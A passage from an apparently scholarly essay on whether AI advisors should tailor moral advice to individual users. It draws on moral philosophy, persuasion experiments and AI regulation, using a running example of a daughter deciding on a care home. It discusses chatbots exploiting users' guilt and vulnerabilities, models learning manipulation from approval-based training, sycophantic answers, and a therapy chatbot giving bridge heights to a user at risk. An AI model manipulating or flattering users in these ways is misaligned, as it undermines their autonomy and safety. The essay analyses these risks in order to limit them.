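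Whether tailoring would preserve more variety depends on what the advisor tailors. If it helps each person reason from her own values and leaves the verdict open, a Catholic and a utilitarian may well reach different answers, and their mistakes will differ too. If it chooses the verdict in advance and tailors only the argument, it could make opinion more uniform than a generic argument would, because loyal, devout and soft-hearted people would each be given a different reason to decide on the care home.

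Agreement produced by tailored arguments would be misleading. When people with different outlooks reach the same conclusion for different reasons, we normally take it as a sign that the conclusion is sound. Here it would only mean that one system had found a way to persuade each of them. If everyone were given the same argument, they would at least recognise it when they discussed it, and a critic could answer it once for everybody.

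The loss of public criticism is thus a problem for all private advice. Tailoring makes it harder to solve, because critics have to compare many conversations to see what the system is doing. This is a reason to let outsiders make such comparisons, even when a system is meant to tailor only for understanding, since its developer may be wrong about which kind of tailoring it does.

### Agreeing without understanding

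The arguments so far also apply to subjects other than ethics, though less often or less strongly. Philosophers who study moral testimony have identified something closer to a difference in kind. Most people would happily take a friend's word on whether animals can suffer, but it seems odd to stop eating meat just because she says it is wrong, without asking why. Alison Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, calls this trusting "pure" moral testimony, meaning a moral claim given without reasons.

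McGrath presented this oddity as a puzzle. If there are moral facts that some people know better than others, relying on a moral expert should be no stranger than relying on a geographer. But if a man slaps a colleague for taking his question uncharitably at a seminar, and his only defence is that a friend told him it was permissible, he seems to have gone wrong in a way that he would not have by taking a friend's word for where Tartu is.

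Hills explains the oddity by saying that what we should want in ethics is moral understanding, which requires more than a true belief. To understand why a moral claim is true, a person has to be able to:

- follow someone else's explanation of it
- explain it in her own words
- draw the conclusion from the reasons
- draw the right conclusion in a similar but different case
- give the right reasons when she knows the conclusion
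- give the right reasons in a similar but different case

One person can give another a true belief in a sentence, but these abilities usually take practice. Understanding helps people judge new cases correctly. Hills also connects it with virtue, because a right action has moral worth only if the person does it for the right reasons. In Kant's example, a shopkeeper who gives correct change purely out of self-interest does the right thing, but his action has no moral worth. Hills thinks the same of a shopkeeper who does so only because someone told him it was right.

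Unlike pure testimony, a tailored argument offers reasons, but they may be the wrong ones. Suppose Helen's father should move because he is in danger at night and she can no longer keep him safe. If the appeal to her conscientiousness convinced her, she has reached the right answer without understanding why it is right. When her aunt becomes forgetful but still sleeps soundly and manages the stairs, Helen may conclude that a responsible person would put her aunt's name down too, even though the reasons for moving her father don't apply.

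Several philosophers would say that this exaggerates the loss. The blog post *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) accepts that relying on testimony is often less than ideal, but denies that this makes it bad. Hills herself allows that people whose judgement is too biased or flawed may do better to trust someone else. She discusses Karen Jones's example of Peter, who is committed to opposing sexism but bad at recognising it, and who should have believed the women who told him that certain men were sexist. Helen's father is equally safe from the stairs whatever her reason for moving him.

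In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, Paulina Sliwa rejects Hills's account of moral understanding. She argues that moral understanding is simply the ability to know right from wrong, and that Hills's list of abilities leaves out the importance of first-hand experience. A daughter who has nursed a dying parent, for example, may know what to do without being able to explain it. If so, an advisor that tested only whether its users could give good explanations would underrate some of the wisest.

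It is also unclear that deference is odd only in ethics. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* finds taking someone's word that God exists at least as suspicious as taking their word on a moral question, and tentatively suggests that relying on others becomes more suspicious the more central a subject is to one's identity. On that principle, the assistant should be especially careful when it tells Helen what her faith requires.

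Despite these objections, the argument from understanding is the best reason to treat ethics differently. Helen loses little if she accepts a neurologist's word about her father's memory without understanding it. But if she accepts a moral verdict without understanding the reasons for it, she will need someone to tell her what to do again when she faces the next decision.

But this counts only against tailoring that leaves out understanding, and it partly supports tailoring that aims at understanding. Hills has no objection to advice that a person critically assesses. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* goes further and argues that testimony can itself be a source of moral understanding when two people work on the question together instead of one deferring to the other. A good partner in such a conversation would have to know what Helen finds confusing and which of her commitments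 the answer has to fit. The philosopher Robert Howell worries that a moral belief taken from someone else may stay disconnected from a person's feelings and other beliefs. If the assistant showed Helen how moving her father could be an act of loyalty, it might help her make that connection.

### Persuasive power of any kind

It may be a mistake to single out tailoring, because every argument in this section also applies to some extent to generic chatbots, which can change people's minds without helping them understand anything. In the large British study by Hackenburg and colleagues, personal information added little to the chatbots' persuasive effect, and people in the study by Landes and colleagues deferred to a model that gave no reasons.

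Some people are not worried by this. In *Language models are persuasive*, the psychologist Tom Stafford considers it good news that chatbots persuade people mainly through evidence and argument, since it means people respond to reasons. In terms of the formula, more evidence should raise the chance of convincing people of right claims more than the chance of convincing them of wrong ones.

That may be true when the evidence is accurate and balanced, but the most persuasive versions of Hackenburg's chatbots were also less accurate than average. Evidence is also less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones in ethics than on questions of fact. Helen could know every relevant statistic about falls and fees and still not know how much of her own life she owes her father. An assistant could support either answer with true facts by choosing which ones to include.

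The more basic danger is therefore a system built to win agreement, whether or not it has a profile of its user. A company could delete everything it knew about Helen and still train its assistant to be as convincing as possible, which might produce the pattern of 80% and 70% across all its users. Another company could keep her profile and reward its assistant when she gave a sound answer about her aunt, regardless of what she had decided about her father.

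## What would moral advice lose if tailoring were banned?

Suppose a law required Helen's assistant to answer her exactly as it would answer anyone else who asked whether to move a father with dementia into a care home. The assistant could no longer frighten her by bringing up the night her mother fell. It would also have to ignore that her father walks out of the house at night, that she is exhausted, and that she doesn't yet understand why new locks won't help him. Few defenders of tailoring would object to losing the appeal to her mother's fall, but they think responding to the other facts is most of what makes advice worth having.

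### When psychology is part of the situation

What someone ought to do depends on their circumstances, so advice that ignores the person can be wrong as well as unhelpful. Helen's father goes up and down the stairs at night with nobody awake to watch him. Another man with the same illness may sleep soundly and have three sons on his street. A single answer about care homes would be bad advice for one of the two families.

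An advisor could respond to a ban by giving everyone the same list of conditions, such as "he should move if he wanders at night, unless someone can sit up with him." That works when two or three facts settle the question. But ten facts that may each be true or false make 1,024 combinations, and Helen would have to work out which one is hers, even though she asked for advice because she found that hard.

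A narrower ban could allow tailoring to a person's circumstances but not to their psychology, though psychology is sometimes one of the circumstances. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter describe such a case in *Oughts, Options, and Actualism* (1986). Professor Procrastinate is the best person to review a new book and has time to do it. But if he accepts, he will keep putting the review off and never write it. Jackson and Pargetter think he ought to decline. Other philosophers think he ought to accept, because only his own failing would prevent the review. An advisor that knew nothing about his character would miss the problem and tell him to accept.

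Passing emotions can also affect what a person should do. In *Internal Reasons* (1995), Michael Smith discusses Gary Watson's example of a squash player who has just suffered a humiliating defeat and wants to hit his opponent with his racket. A perfectly calm person would walk over and shake hands, but this player will lash out if he goes near his opponent, so he should leave the court. Smith concludes that a person has reason to do what a fully rational version of himself would advise, given how he actually is.

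Helen's guilt may also change the right answer for her. If she would lie awake worrying that her father had fallen, a home ten minutes away may be a better choice than a slightly nicer one an hour away. The assistant can say this openly, because her guilt is relevant to which home she should choose. Telling her not to be asleep a second time uses the same guilt but doesn't help her choose.

### Reasons that connect with what someone cares about

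According to the British philosopher Bernard Williams, an advisor can't even say what reasons Helen has without knowing what she cares about. In *Internal and External Reasons* (1979), he argued that she has a reason to do something only if she could become motivated to do it by deliberating soundly from her existing motivations. He called these her "subjective motivational set", which includes her desires, loyalties, projects, emotional habits and ways of judging things.

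Sound deliberation corrects factual mistakes. In Williams's example, a man who wants a gin and tonic mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin. He is motivated to mix it with tonic and drink it, but has no reason to. Deliberation can also produce new motives, for instance when someone vividly imagines a choice and discovers that she wants it.

Williams argued from how reasons explain actions. If something is a reason for Helen to act, she must be able to act for that reason, and it would then help explain what she did. But it can explain her action only if it motivates her. So Williams thought that if sound deliberation could never make it motivate her, it isn't a reason for her. In his example, from a story by Henry James, Owen Wingrave's family insist that he has a reason to join the army because his forefathers were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. If nothing he cares about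 could lead him to enlist, then on Williams's view his family are wrong.

If Williams is right, an advisor that had to ignore Helen's values could describe the care home to her but not tell her what reason she has to choose it. However, his account supports only some tailoring, because many things can motivate her without sound deliberation. Suppose her guilt rests on the false belief that she could have saved her mother. An appeal to that guilt would move her without giving her a reason, as in the example of the bottle of petrol.

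Other philosophers believe in external reasons, which apply to a person whatever he cares about. Williams discussed a man who treats his wife badly and has nothing in his motivational set that would lead him to treat her better. Williams would call him selfish or brutal, but would not say that he had a reason to change. Derek Parfit and other defenders of external reasons would say that the wife's suffering is the reason, and that her husband is failing to respond to it. John McDowell adds, in *Might There Be External Reasons?* (1995), that a badly brought-up person may be unable to argue his way to such a reason from his present motives. He might need something more like a conversion to see that he had the reason all along.

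Christine Korsgaard made a different reply in *Skepticism about Practical Reason* (1986). She accepted that reasons must be able to motivate a rational person but denied that they must therefore depend on what the person already wants. If reasoning can itself produce moral motives, even the husband may be able to acquire them.

Moral advice would lose less from a ban if there are external reasons, since the advisor wouldn't need to know the husband's values to tell him that he is frightening his wife. The external view also shows a danger in tailoring to values. An advisor that argued only from what the husband cares about might tell him that divorce is expensive. He might then behave better and still think that his wife's fear doesn't count. The advisor could avoid this by stating the plain reason first, then helping him feel why it matters, perhaps by asking how he felt when his own father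 shouted.

### Questions and explanations that depend on the listener

Socratic questioning cannot be the same for everyone, because each question depends on the previous answer. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates considers the definition of justice as telling the truth and returning what one has borrowed. He asks Cephalus whether one should return weapons to a friend who has since gone mad. Cephalus agrees that one shouldn't, so the definition fails by his own judgement. The example would be pointless for someone who had never found the definition attractive.

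The Socratic assistant that Lara and Deckers proposed would also work from the user's answers. It could do so without a stored profile, so most of it would survive a ban on long-term records, but it would be impossible if advisors were banned from choosing arguments based on the user.

Explanations have to suit the listener too. The Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, treats this as part of respecting someone's right to decide. A person may not be judged unable to understand the relevant information if he could understand an explanation suited to his circumstances, such as one that uses simple language or pictures. Helen's father might be able to say where he wants to live after seeing photographs of two rooms, but not after hearing someone read a brochure.

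Culture can affect the content of advice as well as its wording. In some families, a daughter who made a family decision without her brothers would wrong them, while in others they would expect her to make it alone. A generic answer would still assume one or the other, probably whichever is more common in the model's training data. But an advisor that guessed a family's customs from a surname could give worse advice than a generic one, so it would be better to ask.

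### Evidence that answering someone's own reasons helps

The best-known evidence comes from research on conspiracy theories, whose claims can usually be checked. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 believers to describe a theory and the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo received these answers and the strength of each person's belief, but no personality profile. It then argued against the theory in a conversation of about eight minutes.

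In the first experiment, believers' confidence in their theory fell by 16.8 points more, on a 100-point scale, than that of people who chatted about something unrelated. In the second, the difference was 12.3 points. The researchers followed people up in the first experiment and found that the effect was still there two months later. A professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 sampled claims by the model as true.

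Costello and colleagues suspected that standard rebuttals often fail because people believe the same conspiracy theory for different reasons. Someone who doubts the Moon landing because the flag seems to wave needs to hear that a horizontal rod held it out. That fact won't help someone who thinks radiation would have killed the astronauts.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (*Just the Facts*, 2026) changed one feature of the dialogues at a time to find out what made them work. In an experiment with 1,290 people, the standard dialogue lowered belief by 10.9 points. When the researchers told the model to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument, it relied more on stories and feelings, for instance by asking people to think about the victims of 9/11, and belief fell by only 3.8 points. Neither halving the length of the model's replies nor telling it to inform people instead of persuading them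 made a detectable difference. However, these comparisons could reliably detect only differences of about six or seven points or more.

In another experiment with 903 people, a single message written for each participant had about 79% of the full dialogue's effect (95% credible interval 58% to 101%). Answering a person's stated reasons can evidently work without a long exchange or much rapport.

None of these conditions gave everyone the same rebuttal, so the experiments don't show how much the tailoring itself contributed. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* comes closer to testing this. It describes an experiment with 789 American adults just after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024. Believers who discussed their suspicions with a model ended up less convinced than a comparison group (d = 0.38). But only some of that group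 had read a fact sheet about the attack, while others had talked about something irrelevant. A conversation also differs from a fact sheet in other ways besides tailoring.

The same method can also spread false beliefs. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards was as good at raising belief in conspiracy theories as at lowering it. Even when the method corrects a belief, it may not improve the person's judgement. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reports that such conversations built no lasting skill in telling true claims from false ones. Tailored evidence can therefore change someone's mind without giving her the abilities that Hills considers part of understanding.

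The psychologist Robbie Sutton thinks the longings that drew people to a conspiracy theory remain after they give it up. In Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories*, he compares such theories to junk food, which leaves people hungry. If he is right, an advisor that could never ask why a belief appeals to someone would fail to address those longings.

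### Personal context and personal style

Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, separated what an advisor says about a person's life from how it talks to her. They asked 240 Americans with some investing experience to rank three drug companies, discuss them with GPT-5.4 and rank them again. The model argued for a ranking that the researchers had assigned without regard to the participant's views. For half the participants, the model used every reply to connect the evidence to personal facts such as their work, household, income or values. Independently of this, it matched its manner to the personality of half the participants.

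With personal context, 59.2% of participants changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% without it. Matching the model's manner to their personality had a smaller effect (53.3% compared with 40.8%), which was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Moral advice might therefore lose little if this kind of matching were banned, at least in a single short conversation.

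The effect of personal context is harder to count as a benefit. The companies were about equally good investments and the model's ranking was arbitrary, so the personal facts made its advice more convincing without making it better. Participants felt more influenced but did not rate the advice as more correct. The same facts could have improved the advice if the model had been allowed to use them in its ranking, for example by preferring a steadier company for someone about to retire.

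Health researchers have more evidence on behaviour. Rahman and colleagues cite *Does Tailoring Matter?* by Noar, Benac and Harris (2007), a review of 57 studies of printed health advice. It found that tailored materials did more to change readers' behaviour, though the average effect was small, a correlation of about .07. If half of all readers changed their behaviour, this would correspond to about 54% of those with tailored materials and 46% of the others.

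### A human practice with rules

Counsellors already tailor heavily in motivational interviewing, a method William Miller and Stephen Rollnick developed for people ambivalent about changing their behaviour. The counsellor asks open questions and listens for the client's own reasons to change. If a man says he drinks to relax but hates it when his daughter smells it on him, the counsellor returns to what he said about his daughter. The counsellor is using the man's values and feelings, often with a particular outcome in mind.

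*A Meta-Analysis of Motivational Interviewing* (Lundahl, Kunz and colleagues, 2010) combined 119 studies. On average, motivational interviewing did 0.28 standard deviations better than weak alternatives such as a waiting list or a leaflet. If outcomes follow a bell curve, the average client did better than about 61% of the comparison group. Against other specific treatments, the advantage was only 0.09 standard deviations and not statistically significant. Like the conspiracy experiments, these trials tested a whole method, so they can't isolate the benefit of tailoring.

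Project MATCH, an American trial with 1,726 people who had alcohol problems, tested whether another kind of tailoring, choosing among three treatments based on a patient's traits, would improve results. Of the ten traits in the main analysis, only one made a clear difference. But four sessions based on motivational interviewing worked about as well as twelve sessions of either of the other treatments. Responding to what clients say, as counselors do in motivational interviewing, may matter more than sorting them by type.

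Miller and Rollnick also say that a counsellor should not use the method to steer a client towards an outcome in which the counsellor has a personal stake, especially if he has power over the client. They advise the counsellor to stay neutral and explore both sides equally when an outsider can't say which option would be better for the client, as with having a child or donating a kidney. Under these rules, an assistant that earned a commission from a chain of care homes could not steer Helen towards one of its homes. An impartial assistant would mostly explore both options with her and press her only as far as the danger to her father justified.

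### Knowing about a weakness and exploiting it

An advisor has to notice a user's vulnerability to protect them from it. In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*, Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025) sent chatbots a message from someone who had just lost their job and wanted to know which bridges in New York were taller than 25 metres. One therapy chatbot expressed sympathy and gave the height of the Brooklyn Bridge's towers. A strict ban on tailoring would require that kind of mistake, because the advisor would have to give this person the same answer it would give a tourist.

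In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was about 1.2 million people a week. Asking them directly about suicide is unlikely to give them the idea. Dazzi, Gribble and colleagues (2014) reviewed 13 studies of such questions, and none had found a significant increase in suicidal thoughts.

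Coercion is easy to miss in a moral question. Suppose a woman asks whether it is selfish to see her sister when her husband has told her not to, and mentions that he keeps her bank card. Generic advice about compromise in marriage could make her less safe. The advisor has to recognise that she may be afraid of him, and that he may read her messages.

To protect Helen while she is mourning her mother, the assistant could suggest that her father try the home for two weeks before she makes a permanent decision. This suggestion takes her grief into account to relieve the pressure on her, rather than to add to it as the argument about the stairs does. The assistant could still make the suggestion if it were banned from exploiting her grief, but not if it were banned from knowing about it.

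Even pressure sometimes seems right, for example when someone is suicidal. Many clinicians use a safety plan, designed by Barbara Stanley and Gregory Brown, that asks the person to name the thing most worth living for. In a study of nine emergency departments for US veterans, 3.0% of patients who made a plan and received follow-up calls showed suicidal behaviour within six months, compared with 5.3% of those who got usual care. The departments were not assigned at random, so some of the difference may have other causes.

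If an advisor tried to keep a suicidal woman alive until morning by reminding her of her sister, it would be tailoring for acceptance when she was most vulnerable. Hardly anyone would object, so even a ban limited to tailoring for acceptance would need an exception for immediate danger.

Monitoring users for distress also has drawbacks. Software will sometimes misclassify a dark joke as a serious plan, and people may resent an advisor that treats them as fragile. A company that records a user's grief to protect her could later use that record to sell her something.

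### What each restriction would cost

The table groups the losses from a ban by what the advisor could no longer use. The entries on relevance, understanding and safety are judgements based on the arguments above. The experiments provide some evidence, but only about persuasive force.

| What the advisor could not use | Lost relevance | Lost understanding | Lost safety | Lost persuasive force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
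| Circumstances | Very large, since the verdict may be wrong | Some | Large, for instance if it missed coercion | Possibly large when options are close |
| Knowledge, language and disability | Some | Very large | Some, if users misread a warning | Not measured separately |
| Values | Large if Williams is right, otherwise smaller | Large for Socratic questioning | Small | Uncertain against a good generic argument |
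| Identity | Some, when membership brings duties | Small | Small | Small in most tests |
| Personality | Small, except when it predicts what the person will do | Small | Small | Uncertain, since most evidence is ratings |
| Any knowledge of vulnerabilities | Some | Some, since it could not warn of their effects | Very large | Unknown |
| Vulnerabilities as a means of pressure | None | None | Small, with an exception for immediate danger | Unknown |

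Ordinary advice would lose the most if advisors couldn't take a user's circumstances into account or adapt their explanations to the user. It would lose much less from a ban on appeals to personality, as long as Professor Procrastinate's advisor could still mention his procrastination. Appeals to the user's values are the most disputed case, because how much advice would lose without them depends partly on whether there are external reasons, meaning reasons that apply to people whatever their motivations.

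### Would a ban be cheap or pointless?

In the large British study by Hackenburg and colleagues, personal information added only 0.43 points to a chatbot's persuasive effect. A supporter of a ban on tailoring could argue from this result that moral advice would lose almost nothing, though a critic could reply that the ban would also have little to prevent.

As far as persuasion is concerned, they are both right. Suppose tailoring wins the agreement of an extra share *g* of users, whether or not the advisor's verdict is right, and that the verdict is right with probability *p*. A ban then loses *g* × *p* correct agreements and prevents *g* × (1 − *p*) mistaken ones:

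net loss = *g* × *p* − *g* × (1 − *p*) = *g* × (2*p* − 1)

If *g* is 5 in 1,000 and the advisor is right 80% of the time, a ban loses four correct agreements for every 1,000 users and prevents one mistaken agreement. A smaller *g* reduces both numbers in proportion, so we can't tell from the small effect whether a ban is a good idea.

The other harms of a ban could then easily decide the matter. If an advisor that ignored circumstances gave the wrong verdict to 20 more users in every 1,000, that would do more harm than the entire effect on persuasion. The political experiments could not have detected such a loss, because the researchers told the models which side to argue for and measured how well they defended it. Knowing about the user might have led a model to a better conclusion.

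The effect on persuasion may not always be small, either. In the investment experiment by Rahman and colleagues, personal context raised by 24 percentage points the share of people who changed their ranking. That study was much smaller than the British one and measured something different, but its options were closely matched, and facts such as income and household had some bearing on the choice. Many moral questions, including Helen's, share these features, so a ban might prevent more persuasion there than the political results suggest.

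A narrow rule could be worth having even if the average effect is tiny. If appeals to guilt pushed five bereaved users in every 1,000 into decisions they regretted, a rule against such appeals would protect those five, and the other users would lose almost nothing. Helen's assistant would have to drop the line about being asleep a second time, but it could still tell her about the night staff and the fees, and suggest the two-week stay.

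## What rules could limit tailoring, and could they be enforced?

A good rule would stop Helen's assistant from telling her not to be asleep a second time, but still let it warn her that guilt may be affecting her judgement. Both remarks draw on the same memory, so whether a rule can separate them depends a lot on its wording and on what an inspector could check. The European Union and China already have rules relevant to tailoring, though neither wrote them for moral advice.

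### The EU ban on harmful manipulation

Article 5 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act, which has applied since February 2025, includes bans on manipulation (Article 5(1)(a)) and on exploiting certain vulnerabilities (Article 5(1)(b)). Regulators can fine companies up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking either ban.

According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the original proposal covered only subliminal techniques, and the final text added manipulative and deceptive techniques after amendments from the European Parliament. The original proposal would hardly have applied to an argument that Helen could read for herself.

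A system breaks the ban on manipulation only if it meets four conditions:

- Someone places it on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques are meant to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision and lead her to a decision she would not otherwise have made.
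- That decision causes significant harm to her or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

*EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explains how the Commission interprets these conditions, although the guidelines don't bind the courts. Manipulative techniques, according to the guidelines, typically exploit cognitive biases, psychological vulnerabilities or a person's situation. One of their examples is a system that causes significant harm by using someone's personal data to tailor highly persuasive messages to them.

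The argument about the stairs would probably count as a manipulative technique even if nobody had told the assistant to use it, because the guidelines cover systems that learn manipulation from their training data or from human feedback. Williams and colleagues trained such a model on simulated users' approval. However, the guidelines make an exception for incidental manipulation if the company took suitable precautions.

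It would be harder to show that the argument distorted Helen's decision, since she was already considering the home. A regulator would need good grounds for thinking that guilt appreciably impaired her judgement and that she would otherwise have decided differently. Regulators normally ask how an average member of the targeted group would react, but the guidelines also let them consider a particular individual when the manipulation is very personalised. This matters for Helen because the argument about the stairs would mean little to most people.

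The requirement of significant harm excludes most moral advice. Under the guidelines, harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic, and regulators should consider how severe it is, how long it lasts and whether it can be reversed. If the home is good and Helen can afford it, she has probably suffered none of these harms. She may have decided for a bad reason, but that alone isn't significant harm.

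The Commission reads this condition as allowing some subliminal techniques. In one of its examples, a therapeutic chatbot uses them to steer people towards giving up smoking, which causes them some stress and discomfort. The Commission considers this outside the ban because the discomfort is temporary and the users' health improves. The same defence could presumably cover an assistant that manipulated Helen into a wise decision.

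Some moral advice would still meet the condition. The harm can fall on someone other than the user, so the ban might apply if Helen chose, out of guilt, a home that then neglected her father. It could also apply to a chatbot that convinced a user that suicide was the honourable thing to do. But advice about whether to forgive a brother or report a colleague will seldom cause harm that a regulator could identify, even if it is manipulative.

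The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities covers only those due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The guidelines say that loneliness doesn't qualify because anyone may experience it, and the same reasoning seems to exclude grief and guilt. Exploiting loneliness can still fall under the ban on manipulation if it meets all four of that ban's conditions. Helen's father has dementia, which is a disability, but the assistant is trying to influence Helen, so the vulnerability ban could protect him only if he consulted the assistant himself.

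Consumer law closes part of this gap. The European Commission points out that the EU directive on unfair commercial practices doesn't require significant harm. It might therefore apply if the makers of Helen's assistant took a hidden commission from a chain of care homes, but not if they had nothing to sell and the assistant only changed her view of what daughters owe their fathers.

### Limits on profiling in political advertising

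The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024) sets stricter rules for targeting in online political advertising. An advertiser may use personal data to target people only if it collected the data from them and they gave explicit, separate consent to its use for political advertising. People who refuse must be able to use the online service without receiving political advertisements.

Even with consent, the advertiser may not profile people using special categories of data under EU data protection law, which include ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs, health and sexual orientation. The advertiser must also tell recipients which groups it targeted, what kinds of data it used and why, and whether it used AI. It must keep records, publish the results of an annual risk assessment and give information about its targeting to vetted researchers and journalists on request.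 Data protection authorities supervise compliance.

None of these rules applies to Helen's conversation, which isn't political advertising. The special categories would also be a poor guide for a law on what a moral advisor may use. Under such a law, the assistant could not profile Helen by her Catholic faith, even if she wanted advice that took it seriously. A strict version might also stop it from using her father's dementia. But it could still use her conscientiousness, and her guilt too, unless a court decided that her guilt was information about her health.

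Disclosure rules would also need to change. A political campaign usually prepares a limited number of advertisements and chooses who will see each one, so it can describe its methods in advance. A chatbot, however, writes a new argument every time Helen replies. A single notice that it uses "information from your conversations" would not tell her why the chatbot had mentioned her mother.

### China's rules on human-like services

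China has regulated AI services that offer sustained emotional interaction simulating human personality traits and ways of thinking (Chen, *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services*, 2026). The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other government bodies published the rules in April 2026 and identified emotional dependency and psychological harm among the risks (Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, 2026). The rules took effect on 15 July.

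The World Internet Conference (2026) reports that the measures ban emotional manipulation that induces users to make irrational decisions. They also ban content that makes users emotionally dependent in a way that could distort their real relationships.

This rule comes closer to covering the argument about the stairs than the EU's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities does, because it applies to emotional manipulation of anyone, not only of certain groups. But moving Helen's father may be rational, in which case the rule probably would not apply. Officials would also have to decide which answers to a moral question are irrational, and they might enforce their own morality.

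The scope of the rules is another problem. They would probably cover a companion app that comforted Helen every evening and gradually became her main adviser, but not an assistant that answered one question about care homes, even if both used her guilt in the same way.

### Developers' own rules

OpenAI and Anthropic publish rules for their own models. In the October 2025 version of its rules, called the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) promises not to allow its models to be used to manipulate people or undermine human autonomy, and says this applies wherever the models are deployed.

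The Model Spec also limits personalisation. It gives each instruction a level of authority. The lowest level consists of guidelines, which a user's history can override without the user asking. For instance, the model avoids swearing by default, but the context of a conversation can change that. In ChatGPT and OpenAI's other consumer products, personalisation may never override a higher-level rule. Other companies that build on OpenAI's models are only encouraged to follow this principle, so it might not bind an assistant funded by a chain of care homes.

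OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe an August 2026 update to the Model Spec. The listed changes concern teenagers, false premises and the limits of what the model can do, but not manipulation. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, shows that an earlier version had a specific rule against facilitating the targeted manipulation of political views. Such a rule would not help Helen, because her question about her father is moral but not political.

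OpenAI may be reluctant to write detailed rules about moral influence. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that if OpenAI trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". But a rule about how a model may argue doesn't require OpenAI to decide what Helen owes her father.

The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 says more about methods of persuasion. It tells Claude to appeal to emotions only when the appeal is accurate and relevant, and not to use techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses. It also says that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong.

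The warning about guilt passes the disclosure test easily, because it is a disclosure. It is less clear whether the argument about the stairs breaks the rule about emotions, since the danger is real and fear of it is appropriate. But the assistant could hardly admit to Helen that it had mentioned her mother for effect, so the disclosure test rules out an appeal that a check for accuracy would allow.

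A developer can train a model on such rules, but the model may not follow them. OpenAI says that its models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes tests that OpenAI uses to measure how well its models follow the spec. A company can also rewrite its rules whenever it likes, and users generally can't enforce them.

### Six possible rules

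Lawmakers or developers could limit tailoring more directly. The table compares six possible rules, using Helen's case. Each rule fails to prevent at least one harm and blocks at least one benefit.

| Rule | A harm it misses | A good it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| No access to personal data | Helen mentions her mother's fall in her question, and the assistant uses it against her | It can't recall that her father has already walked out of the house twice this month |
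| A list of forbidden traits, such as religion, personality and emotional state | It notices that she checks every bill twice and appeals to her love of order | It can't warn her that guilt may be affecting her judgement |
| No tailoring for acceptance | It tells her to keep her father at home because she seems to hope for that answer | It can't press her to act tonight after her father has been out in the snow |
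| Disclosure of what it tailored and why | She knows why it mentioned her mother, and the guilt moves her anyway | It can't simply be gentle with her, because it has to explain that it is being gentle |
| Equally tailored arguments for the opposing view | It uses her guilt twice, once for each decision | It can't give her a clear warning about the stairs without arguing just as hard for ignoring it |
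| Tailoring only at the user's request | She asks for "advice that suits me" and gets the argument about the stairs | It can't suggest a two-week trial stay because of her grief unless she thinks to ask |

A ban on access to personal data would be the easiest to enforce, because an inspector could look at what the company's software passes to the model. But a ban that covered only stored records would still let the assistant use what Helen wrote that day and any traits it inferred from her writing. If the ban covered her messages too, the assistant couldn't advise her at all.

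A rule against tailoring arguments to certain traits is easy to write but hard to apply. An assistant can treat a user as conscientious even if the word "conscientious" appears nowhere in its records or instructions, so an inspector who searched only for the word would miss it. She would have to test whether the assistant's answers change when a user shows signs of the trait.

A ban on tailoring for acceptance comes closest to addressing the problem, but whether tailoring breaks the ban depends on its purpose. An inspector could look for evidence of that purpose in the assistant's hidden instructions and in what its training rewarded. Strong evidence would be that the company rewarded the assistant whenever users adopted its view. But rewarding it for user satisfaction might produce much the same behaviour without any mention of agreement. The ban also covers only conclusions chosen in advance,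 so it would still allow sycophancy, in which the assistant adjusts its conclusion to please Helen.

If an assistant had to argue both sides, the pressure from each might cancel out, leaving Helen to compare the reasons. An inspector could easily check that both arguments were there, but she would have to test them on readers to learn whether they were equally persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the amount of information predicted persuasion well, so a company could include both arguments and still favor one side by giving ten precise facts for it and three vague ones for the other. When the case for one side is weak, the rule would require the assistant to make it look better than it is.

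Tailoring on request respects Helen's right to decide how she is advised, and the company could keep a record of her choice. But one click could permit far too much tailoring. A better version would follow the EU's requirement of separate consent for political advertising, so that Helen could let the assistant use information about her finances but not her bereavement. The service would also have to be equally good if she refused, since otherwise most people would agree to everything. Even then, someone who asks for blunt personal advice late at night may no longer want it in the morning.

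### Do warnings protect people?

Requiring disclosure is attractive because the assistant could still use whatever it knew about Helen, and she could discount any argument she thought was aimed at her weak points. This works only if people can resist a message they know is tailored to them.

Carrella and colleagues (2025) found, in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, that messages tailored to their readers still had a persuasive advantage when the readers had been warned. This suggests that a rule requiring only labels is unlikely to remove that advantage.

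The flood-barrier and headset experiments weakly suggest that disclosure can have some effect, but neither isolated that effect, so they don't outweigh a direct test of warnings.

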